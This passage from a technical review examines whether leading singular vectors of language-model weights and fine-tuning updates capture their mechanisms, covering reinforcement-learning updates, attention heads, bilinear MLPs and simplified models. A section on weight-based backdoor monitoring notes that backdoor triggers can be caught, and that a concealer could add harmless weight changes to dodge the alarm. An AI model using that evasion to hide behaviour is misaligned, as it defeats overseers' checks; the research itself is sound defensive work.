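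In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) say they scale up the component because it would otherwise be too small to take effect. They do not report the accuracy without scaling. One could settle the matter by measuring that accuracy, and by subtracting the leading component from the full update to see how much of the improvement remains.

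Cai and colleagues compared the leading component with other single components. The leading one worked best, and performance declined gradually as the singular values fell. Several other strong components still improved reasoning substantially by themselves, which fits the possibility that many components of the update change the model's behaviour in the same way.

### Why the test fails for supervised fine-tuning

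The leading component recovers far less after other kinds of training. Cai and colleagues treat this as evidence that rank-one dominance is characteristic of reinforcement learning. The stable ranks and enlargements below are approximate because they are calculated from Cai and colleagues' average norms.

| Training | Average norm of update | Leading component's share of norm | Stable rank | Enlargement | Accuracy recovered on MATH-500 |
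|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 27 | 5.2 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 77 | 8.8 | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own outputs | 1.46 | 10.5% | 92 | 9.6 | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 169 | 13 | 2.5% |
| Distillation on another model's outputs | 21.24 | 12.6% | 63 | 7.9 | 1.5% |

The recovered accuracy falls steadily as the update gets larger, but it does not follow the stable rank. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, has the second most concentrated spectrum and the worst recovery. Here, the size of the update predicts recovery better than its closeness to rank one does, although five cases with different starting models and data cannot establish a rule.

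The very low figures suggest that the enlarged component damages the model. The supervised run started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 73.9% of MATH problems in Wei and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning. If the 2.5% is a relative accuracy, like the paper's other results, the rank-one version solves almost no problems. Multiplying one component of a large update by 13 could easily cause this. A fairer comparison would try several smaller scales and report the best for each kind of training.

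Scale is only part of the explanation, however. Keeping the strongest 90% of the components requires hardly any enlargement, yet it recovered only 47% of the accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with the earlier finding that a fine-tuned BERT model depends on its smallest singular values.

The source of the training text also seems to matter more than the algorithm. A model needs to change less when it trains on text it might have written itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. In the table, distillation on the model's own outputs likewise gives a much smaller update and much better recovery than distillation on another model's outputs.

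Reasoning gains may also be unusually easy to reproduce. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answer, roughly its opening sentence, and let the original model continue from there with its weights unchanged. It performed nearly as well as the fully updated model. These openings often began with words such as "Alright", and they seem to make the model work more carefully. If an opening sentence can produce most of the gain, it is less surprising that a rank-one change to each matrix can too.

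### Separating reasoning from everything else

Ye and colleagues asked what the other components contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, both with GRPO. In a second version of each run, they replaced the accumulated update with its leading component every ten steps and then continued training.

Ordinary training earned much higher rewards on the training questions but was only marginally better on test questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the other components mostly raise the training reward without improving reasoning, a problem they call implicit reward overfitting. This is plausible, but the training curve shows the average reward of sampled answers, while the test curve shows accuracy. Computing the same reward on unseen questions would show whether the extra reward fails to carry over.

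They also extracted the leading component once, at the end of training, from models that other groups had released. They tested instruction-following, general knowledge and safety. In the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 percentage points:

| Model | Instruction-following (IF-Eval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
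|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |

A fifth model improved on three of the four tests, including safety, where its score rose from 45.2 to 66.1. Its training had also included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, so discarding most of the update may have undone some of the damage from those rounds.

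The losses in the table show that a rank-one update can match the original's mathematics scores without matching its other abilities. Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to the missing components, which they say preserve those abilities. But enlarging the remaining component could also be responsible. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.7 on instruction-following, 74.6 on MMLU and 78.3 on safety. The rank-one version scores lower on all three. Exaggerating one component might explain why the model falls below its starting point, which leaving out part of the update does not explain by itself.

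Ye and colleagues also argue from the shape of the spectrum that the weaker components are not noise. After a large first value and a rapid initial drop, the singular values decline almost in a straight line. But a square random matrix has nearly the same profile, apart from the large first value, so the test scores are better evidence that the weaker components matter.

The theoretical argument for rank-one dominance relies on the gradient being an average of rank-one matrices, but such an average can have full rank. The gradient in supervised fine-tuning is also an average of rank-one matrices, so this property cannot explain why the two kinds of training differ.

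### How the leading component develops

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tracked σ1 as a share of the sum of all singular values of the update. In full fine-tuning this share rose gradually early in reinforcement learning. With LoRA, it reached higher values and kept rising. (They call it an energy ratio, but it uses the singular values themselves and not their squares.)

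Part of the difference follows from LoRA's design. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the largest must be at least 6.25% of their sum. In a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the largest is about 0.06% of the sum. Comparing the LoRA update with a random matrix of the same rank would show how much of the concentration comes from training.

The two teams disagree about whether the leading component changes predictably. Cai and colleagues fitted a linear relation between its output direction at each checkpoint and the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914. But their method, partial least squares, can fit even random vectors very well when the vectors have many more entries than there are checkpoints, and each direction has thousands of entries. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test, fitting the first ten checkpoints and predicting the next five. For more than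 half of the updates, the prediction was worse than using the average.

Wei and colleagues also describe updates as rank one, but in a different sense. Like Xu with the arithmetic networks, they look for the main direction in which the weights move during training, though separately for each matrix. The resulting update can have any rank.

Their result is impressive as a forecast. From the first 15% of training, they extrapolated along this direction and reached 71.6% on MATH with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 71.5% for full training. With Qwen3-4B-Base they reached 85.6%, compared with 85.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base they used the first 20% and reached 87.4%, compared with 88.5%. They predicted the distance as well as the direction, so they did not need to match the norm of the final update. But someone interpreting the weight changes cannot read one input direction and one output direction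 from their result.

### Updates that can only be rank one

Rank-one LoRA adapters can have large effects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rank-one adapter can induce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated questions. The adapters trained on 1,000 reasoning transcripts, described at the start, are another example.

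These experiments show that a rank-one change is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rank constraint, makes the same change. Explaining the adapter therefore explains only one way to produce the behaviour, and a fully fine-tuned model may produce it differently.

Ye and colleagues trained rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and measured their similarity to the leading component of the full update. It was close to zero in every layer. A cosine similarity that low would suggest that rank-one and full training find different solutions, but the formula they print multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, instead of adding up the products. Under this formula, two identical rank-one matrices with 4,096 rows and columns and Gaussian singular vectors would score about 0.0007 instead of 1. If their code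 follows the formula, the near-zero values are uninformative.

Their other measurement, the angle between corresponding vectors, does not have this flaw. The adapter's write vector was consistently closer to the update's leading output direction than its read vector was to the leading input direction. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts what the model tends to output, while the inputs that need the adjustment are too varied for one vector to capture. If so, interpretations of a rank-one adapter's read vector are less trustworthy than interpretations of its write vector.

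### Using leading directions as an alarm

A leading direction can be useful even if the update is far from rank one. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights, and monitors how closely the model's activations align with them. Unusually strong alignment suggests that an input has triggered behaviour the fine-tuning added. The method needs no examples of that behaviour, which is valuable when someone has hidden it on purpose.

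They tested it on models with backdoors, in which a secret trigger switches off the safety training. The method stopped up to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. For models trained to forget a topic, it recognised questions about that topic with 95.42% accuracy in the best case.

An alarm only has to separate some inputs from others, which is a weaker requirement than reproducing the update's effect. A component with 4% of the energy can do this well if the new behaviour activates it strongly and ordinary text does not. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because a behaviour that depends on weaker components might never trigger one, and someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could add large but harmless weight changes that supply the leading singular vectors instead.

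## Do the leading singular vectors correspond to the network's mechanisms?

A rank-one approximation can match a matrix's outputs and still misdescribe how the network produces them. The SVD picks perpendicular directions that are as strong as possible, and there is no particular reason to expect a network's computation to be organised that way. In the head that finds the largest number, the leading component does match the mechanism. For larger networks, there is fairly good evidence that many singular vectors are meaningful, but much weaker evidence that the leading one is the most informative.

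### Putting singular vectors into words

If a singular vector of a language model's weights lies in the residual stream, one can interpret it by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and looking at the tokens that score highest. In the 24-layer model GPT-2 Medium, many singular vectors of the value-output and MLP matrices give lists of related words, for example about fire, social media or law, while those of random matrices do not.

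The leading singular vector is often an exception. Its list tends to have the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. When people judged the lists for 40 singular vectors from each layer's MLP input matrix, the leading ones were mostly unreadable, and those a little further down were the clearest. GPT-3 did not find the leading lists less readable, but it also tended to invent meanings for unrelated words. The same projection gives few readable lists for query-key matrices, perhaps because many heads attend to tokens based on position or grammar rather than topic.

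*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the value-output matrices of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, and describes each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few text concepts. In its examples, even leading vectors are readable. One combines "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", another is about winter landscapes, and a third is about things that come in pairs.

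The algorithm favors concepts that resemble the ones it has already selected, so some of the descriptions' coherence comes from the algorithm itself. Without this preference, the descriptions fitted the vectors well but mixed unrelated concepts. Better evidence for the descriptions is that CLIP's classification accuracy barely changed when the singular vectors in the last layer were replaced with their reconstructions from concepts.

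### Testing the readings by deletion

If a component concerns fire, deleting it should affect the word "fire" more than other words. This holds in one late head of GPT-2 Medium. When a prompt calls for "fire", deleting the head's fire component lowers the probability of that word more than deleting its other components does, and deleting its ice component raises the probability. But a single deletion rarely changes the text the model generates, because other heads and layers have similar effects.

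Gentile and colleagues got a larger effect by deleting many components at once. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a seabird in a forest. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose concepts described backgrounds, and the team set their singular values to zero:

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
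|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random components deleted | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads deleted | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background components deleted | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random deletions show that removing arbitrary components does not help. However, deleting whole heads chosen by an earlier method achieves about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from finding the right heads. Other edits had smaller effects. Suppressing components related to nudity and violence raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved the safe image only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

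Deleting a group of components also provides little evidence about the individual vectors in it. The deletion removes the group's combined effect, so the result would be the same if the true mechanisms were mixtures of those vectors. Supporting an interpretation of a single vector requires deleting or changing that vector alone.

### Channels between attention heads

Singular vectors can also show how one head influences another. Suppose an early head writes along a direction u, and one singular component of a later head's query-key matrix reads the attended token along a direction v. Through that component, the early head's output changes the later head's attention score in proportion to u·v.

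Comparing whole heads can miss such a connection. A common score is the Frobenius norm of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of their norms. If two heads in a 768-dimensional residual stream each have 64 equally strong components in random directions, making one output direction of the first head exactly match one input direction of the second raises the score by only 8%. But the dot product for that pair is 1, compared with a typical value of 0.04 for random pairs, so a search over components finds the match easily.

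In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found heads that communicate through one or two singular components. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method for tracing what makes a head attend to a token in a particular prompt. They project the output of every earlier head and layer onto each singular vector of the head's query-key matrix, which gives one candidate signal for each pair of output and singular vector. They estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then remove the strongest ones until the weight drops below a threshold. They repeat this for the heads that wrote those signals to trace the computation back through the network.

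They applied it to three tasks, the best known of which is indirect object identification. In one prompt, Jack and Kelly visited a garden, and the text ends after "Jack gave a basketball to", so the correct next word is "Kelly". Most of the signals used a single singular direction. On indirect object identification, traces of GPT-2 Small averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

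The causal test for attention is built into the method, since removing the selected signals must lower the attention weight. Removing subsets of the signals also often affected the model's performance on the task, even though it barely changed the residual stream (cosine similarity of about 0.99). This is good evidence that the signals matter, but weaker evidence that singular directions are the natural units, because the method considers no other directions and stops as soon as it has removed enough.

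Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts that activate it most. In a second test, the description fitted those texts reliably better than random texts for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Query-key directions can therefore be interpretable even when projecting them onto the vocabulary gives nothing useful.

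### The same head can use different directions

A head can use different signals in different prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the traces fell into two clusters depending on whether the recipient of the object is named first or second in the opening clause. For head 9 in layer 9, a head that copies the recipient's name, the signals in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity.

When the recipient's name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and this mark led the copying head to attend to the name. When the name came first, that mark didn't help, and the copying head relied on more general signals about repeated and parallel structures. An interpreter who read only one component of the copying head could correctly explain only half the prompts.

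In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording of the prompt instead. A multilingual model used many of the same heads for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, but partly different signals. The traces differed more between less closely related languages. The correlation between trace distance and language distance was 0.88, although four languages give only six pairs.

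Rotary position embedding adds another complication because it makes a head's query-key matrix depend on the distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues move the rotation from this matrix to the token vectors, so that each head has one matrix and one SVD for all distances. The dependence doesn't go away, however, because an earlier head must write along a different residual-stream direction at each position to reach a given singular direction.

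### Important components are often not the strongest

If a head's leading components performed most of its function, keeping the few with the largest singular values should work about as well as choosing components by experiment. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested this in GPT-2 Small. They gave every singular component of every attention and MLP matrix a multiplier between 0 and 1, then trained only the multipliers, with a penalty on their sum, to keep the model's predictions close to the original's. For most matrices, they replaced the suppressed part of the input with activations from a slightly different prompt, so that later layers still received realistic vectors.

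The KL divergence in the table measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which both models give the same answer.

| Task | Components suppressed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy (original → new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% | 79% → 70% |
| Later year than a given one | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% | not reported |
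| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% | 77% → 75% |

The chosen components gave a much lower KL divergence than an equal number of the strongest components or of random ones. The paper says that the suppression has minimal impact, which is fair for pronouns but generous for the other two tasks. (The low exact match on years is less serious than it looks, because many different years are correct answers.)

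Head 6 in layer 9, which copies names, shows why the size of a component's singular value is a poor guide to its role in the head's task. The leading query-key component responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other token, whatever the task. The seventh component separates people from actions, averaging +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave" in one set of prompts. The 28th component picks out names, usually more strongly at their first mention. Truncating this matrix to rank one would keep a real function of the head, its response to the first token, but lose the components that distinguish names.

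Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their multipliers can only turn fixed singular vectors up or down, which may exclude better directions. A useful control would be to rotate the singular vectors within each matrix, train new multipliers on the rotated directions, and see whether more directions are needed. If they aren't, sparsity alone would not be a reason to prefer the SVD.

They also changed the pronoun the model predicts by replacing the activations of a few gender-related components with their average for the opposite gender. This flipped nearly all predictions, but only after they multiplied the components' singular values by a large factor, 20 in one version. As with the enlarged weight updates in the previous section, the result does not show how much the components contribute at their normal strength.

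### Bilinear MLPs

In an ordinary MLP, the nonlinear function between the two weight matrices makes it hard to infer anything about the whole layer from their singular vectors. A bilinear MLP avoids this problem by multiplying the input by two matrices and then multiplying the results entry by entry, so neuron a outputs (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x). Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of these products and can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is called an interaction matrix.

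Only the symmetric part of Q affects the result, because the antisymmetric part contributes zero when both inputs are equal. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output becomes

xᵀQx = λ1(v1·x)² + λ2(v2·x)² + …

This is exact for the whole layer. The singular values of Q are the absolute values of the λs, so truncation keeps the terms with the largest |λ|.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) first used this method on handwritten digit classifiers. Each digit's leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of that digit, and keeping only a handful per digit hardly changed the accuracy. Networks trained from different random starts had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

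In the most convincing case, the leading component is the network's mechanism, and this can be checked because the labeling rule was known. The network was trained to detect whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten "1" or its negative. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and its eigenvector was the target image. The network squares the input's projection onto this eigenvector, so the component responds equally to the image and its negative, as the labeling rule requires.

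Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build faint masks that, when added to an image, made the network classify it as a different digit. A mask along the eigenvector itself could also activate overlapping eigenvectors of other digits. So for each of the ten strongest positive eigenvectors in a set, they chose the direction that activates it and none of the others. Masks built from these directions caused more errors than masks with the same pixels in random order, so the directions affect the network's outputs as the analysis predicts.

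For language, they trained transformers with bilinear MLPs and used the features found by a sparse autoencoder as outputs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. A single eigenvector predicted the strength of an active feature with an average correlation of about 0.65, which accounts for about 42% of the variance. Two eigenvectors gave most features a correlation above 0.75. The 0.65 average excludes inputs on which the feature is inactive, where the correlation was generally lower. They did not causally test these approximations as they did with the image masks.

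### Why an AND gate needs two eigenvectors

A single eigenvector does not fully capture one feature in their smallest language model, because the feature's interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The feature is active after a negation such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely if the context would otherwise call for a negative word.

Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign are what one would expect from an AND gate. Let n be a direction for negation and s a direction for negative sentiment, with length one and perpendicular to each other. The gate computes (n·x)(s·x), which equals

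¼((n + s)·x)² − ¼((n − s)·x)²

The eigenvectors therefore point along n + s and n − s, not along n and s, and the eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Without the negative term, the output is still 1 when both features are present, but it is ¼ instead of 0 when only one is present, so the layer no longer requires both.

The matrix nsᵀ computes the same function and has rank one. Its singular vectors are the two features, n and s. Taking its symmetric part gives the rank-two matrix above without changing any output. So when an interaction matrix's two inputs are the same vector, the function the layer computes doesn't determine the matrix's rank or its singular vectors.

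### Two mechanisms inside one component

The leading component can also merge two separate mechanisms. Suppose a matrix detects a direction b and writes b, and also detects a direction d and writes d:

W = bbᵀ + ddᵀ

Let b and d have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. They might stand for cats and dogs, which a network could represent with similar vectors. Then Wb = b + 0.8d and Wd = 0.8b + d. Adding and subtracting these gives

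W(b + d) = 1.8(b + d) and W(b − d) = 0.2(b − d)

so the singular values are 1.8 and 0.2. The gap ratio is 9 and the leading component has 98.8% of the energy. By the usual measures, this matrix is very close to rank one.

But the leading singular vector lies halfway between b and d, about 18 degrees from each. An interpreter would probably label it "pets". The second singular vector points along b − d and means something like "cat rather than dog". Neither vector corresponds to one of the two mechanisms that make up the matrix.

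The rank-one approximation gives the same output for b and d. Its error on these two inputs is only 4%, because the original matrix also gives them nearly equal outputs. The error is larger on inputs that activate only one mechanism. For a suitable unit input perpendicular to d, the matrix returns 0.6b, and for the corresponding input perpendicular to b, it returns 0.6d. The approximation returns the same vector for both inputs, with an error of 32% in each case.

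Data weighting does not solve this. If these two inputs are equally common, the data-weighted SVD gives the same rank-one approximation as the ordinary SVD. One component cannot represent two mechanisms, and the best compromise is their average.

Merging is less serious when one mechanism is much stronger. If the matrix is bbᵀ + 0.1ddᵀ instead, the leading singular vector is less than 3 degrees from b. The second is still of little use for identifying d, because it has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 56 degrees from d.

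### More features than dimensions

Mechanisms with overlapping directions are probably common, because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at a time, the interference between them stays small enough that the network still works.

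The SVD of a matrix has no more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so it cannot give each feature its own direction when there are more features than dimensions. For example, a matrix might detect and write each of three unit vectors that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three rank-one parts sum to 1.5 times the identity on that plane. Both singular values are therefore 1.5, which doesn't reveal that there are three mechanisms, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors.

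Singular vectors can still match features. If a matrix reads perpendicular features, writes them along perpendicular directions and gives each a different strength, the SVD recovers them exactly, up to sign. A head with 64 dimensions that handles a few features may come close to this, which would be consistent with the interpretable components in CLIP and GPT-2. Pearce and colleagues expect perpendicular eigenvectors to become harder to interpret as the number of important components grows.

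### When a small change turns the singular vectors

Two singular values do not have to be equal to cause trouble. If they are close, a small change in the weights can turn the singular vectors a long way. Consider

```
[ 1.01  0 ]        [ 1.01  0.01 ]
[ 0     1 ]   →    [ 0.01  1    ]
```

The leading singular vector of the first matrix points along the first coordinate. Adding e to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal two-by-two matrix turns this vector by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2e/(difference between the diagonal entries). Here tan 2θ = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the vector turns by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 1, the same change turns it by only 0.06 degrees.

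Wedin's theorem gives a general limit. If a matrix changes by E, with spectral norm ‖E‖, the angle θ between the old and new leading singular vectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σ1 − σ2 − ‖E‖)

provided the denominator is positive. The same limit holds for the input and the output vector. For diag(10, 1) it gives 0.01/8.99, which is again 0.06 degrees. For diag(1.01, 1) the denominator is zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

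A moderate gap between the first two singular values is enough to keep the leading singular vector stable under a small perturbation E. If ‖E‖ is 1% of σ1 and σ1/σ2 is 2, the vector turns by at most 1.2 degrees. But in many spectra the singular values fall gradually. If 64 singular values decline tenfold in total, by a constant factor at each step, neighbouring values differ by less than 4%, and a perturbation of 1% of σ1 can turn the leading vector by about 15 degrees.

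In such a case, the space spanned by the group of singular vectors with similar singular values still remains stable, as long as a clear gap separates the group from the rest. Interpretations of individual vectors deep in the spectrum, such as the 28th component of the name-copying head, therefore need an extra check. One can add small random changes to the weights and see whether the vector keeps its direction, or compare the vector across checkpoints from late in training.

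However, the stability of a leading singular vector is not evidence that it corresponds to a single mechanism. In the example with cats and dogs, the leading vector is an average of two mechanisms, yet it hardly moves when the weights change a little, because the gap ratio is 9.

### Rank-one parts that need not be perpendicular

One response is to keep the idea of rank-one parts but drop the requirement that they be perpendicular. The difficulty is that this allows infinitely many answers. For any angle t, let

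p = b cos t + d sin t and q = d cos t − b sin t

Then ppᵀ + qqᵀ is the same matrix as bbᵀ + ddᵀ. When t = 0, p and q are b and d, and when t = 45 degrees, they are the components of the SVD. The weights alone do not determine which pair describes the mechanism.

The inputs can help to decide between the two decompositions. For each input that engages only one mechanism, the decomposition into b and d needs one part, while the SVD needs both components. If most of a network's inputs engage only a few mechanisms at once, one can look for parts that sum to the weights, with as few as possible needed for each input.

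Parameter decomposition follows this approach. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for parts that give the shortest description of the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) extend the approach in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dividing weight matrices into rank-one parts that may overlap. Gentile and colleagues point out that these factorisations have to be learned and depend on data, whereas an SVD needs only the weights. If two parts are always active together in the data, the method cannot distinguish them.

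### Structure that a list of directions leaves out

Even the right directions may not fully describe a mechanism. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model learns to represent the board from the moves alone. For each of the 64 squares, three directions in its 512-dimensional residual stream show whether the square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. These 192 directions identify the contents of a square with 99% accuracy.

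Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content, because a list of 192 separate directions does not show that "D3 is empty" and "D4 is empty" have anything in common. The probe converts the network's internal vector into a matrix B and scores each pair of square and content by the bilinear form rᵀBf. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for contents, it was also 99% accurate. When they used it to change the network's internal representation of the board, the predicted moves matched the new board almost perfectly, but the separate directions worked equally well.

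The separate directions computed from the probe agree closely with those found independently. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. An SVD of the 192 directions would give perpendicular mixtures of squares and contents. Truncating it would discard some of these mixtures without revealing that the same three contents recur on every square.

The dimension and parameter counts are weaker evidence of shared structure than the paper implies. With 64 dimensions, the probe could give each square its own coordinate and share nothing between squares, so 52 is only a mild compression. The probe has 58% as many parameters as the separate directions, but most of that reduction comes from using two dimensions for three contents, which loses nothing because the softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores. The arrangement of the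 learned square vectors is better evidence, because it reflects the rows and columns of the board although nothing in the probe's design required it.

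## Does an approximation that matches on familiar inputs also match on new ones?

Researchers usually check an approximation on the same kind of data they used to find it. But people want interpretations partly to predict what a network will do on new inputs, and an approximation that matches the network on familiar data may not match it there.

For example, the relative error of a rank-one approximation depends on the angle between the input and v1, so it can be small on familiar inputs that lie close to v1 and large on new ones that don't.

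### Projecting queries and keys

Interpreters often simplify a head's queries and keys instead of its weights. They run the network on sample data, collect these vectors, and use an SVD to find the few directions that hold most of their energy. Let A be the query weights and B the key weights, and let the columns of P be k such directions. Projecting a query Ax and a key By onto these directions gives the score

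(PPᵀAx)·(PPᵀBy) = xᵀ(AᵀPPᵀB)y

because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. The head therefore behaves exactly as if its query weights were PPᵀA and its key weights PPᵀB, and its query-key matrix has rank at most k. With a single direction p, the matrix is (Aᵀp)(Bᵀp)ᵀ, which has rank one.

Like the data-weighted SVD, this approximation depends on the sample data, but it minimises the error in the queries and keys rather than in the scores. If the queries have large components in a direction in which no key has any component, the projection may keep that direction even though it contributes nothing to any score.

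### Brackets nested in brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well such projections predict a network's behaviour on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back.

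Each layer had one attention head with 32 dimensions. The first head seems to compute how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses this depth to attend to the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second head, using directions from 1,000 training sequences. They then compared the original and simplified networks on several test sets:

- Seen structures: new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with other bracket types.
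- Unseen structures: sequences with patterns that did not occur in training, in one set of up to 32 symbols and one of longer sequences.
- Unseen depths: sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

The original networks were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen structures and about 75% accurate on unseen depths. Accuracy was measured only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

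Friedman and colleagues measured how often a simplified network made the same final prediction as the original. They also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' attention weights, which is zero if the weights are identical. When the simplified network kept only four of the 32 dimensions, its predictions matched the original's almost 100% of the time on seen structures. On unseen structures, it departed considerably from the original, which still answered almost everything correctly. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original could do.

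The seen structures were also an unusually easy test because no sequence in that set was longer than 30 brackets. Long patterns rarely repeat, since even 30 balanced brackets can be arranged in about 9.7 million ways, ignoring bracket types. Friedman and colleagues also tested new sequences from the training distribution. Nearly all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. The four-dimensional projection therefore fails even on typical sequences of the kind it was fitted to. Only the unseen depths clearly test inputs outside the training distribution.

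Friedman and colleagues found the opposite error with a different simplification, in which they gave all of the second head's attention to its highest-scoring token. The simplified network matched the original on every test set except unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone using it to interpret the original would therefore have overestimated the original's ability.

### What the projection loses

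Among the unseen nesting depths, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. At shallower depths, the two networks made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

These mistakes are consistent with how the head represents depth. Its third singular direction separates odd depths from even ones, which helps because a bracket and its partner always have the same parity of depth. But that direction does not distinguish depth 4 from depth 6. The strongest directions thus capture depth only coarsely, and finer distinctions seem to depend partly on weaker directions. Beyond depth ten, the two networks' errors diverged, so the simplified network explains some of the original's mistakes at familiar depths but not at new ones.

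Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

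The gap was also small for spaces and Java keywords, which often follow from the nearby text, but larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier. Keeping 16 of one head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

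Approximations sometimes match on new inputs too. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. Simplifying their heads caused no visible gap from the original networks when the test used the verb "jump" in new combinations, and a small gap when the test sequences were longer than those in training. An earlier study found that networks that handle "jump" well represent it much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would probably work for "jump" too.

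### Three dimensions for four answers

A low-rank description can also work in a large model but only for particular inputs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions. It found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer (A, B, C or D) and make the model more likely to output that letter.

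For each of these heads, they collected the queries at the final token and the keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the average query and the average key, then applied an SVD to the differences. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variance. They then added the averages back and used the low-rank queries and keys at these positions, leaving the rest of each head's attention unchanged. The model did as well as it had with the full queries and keys.

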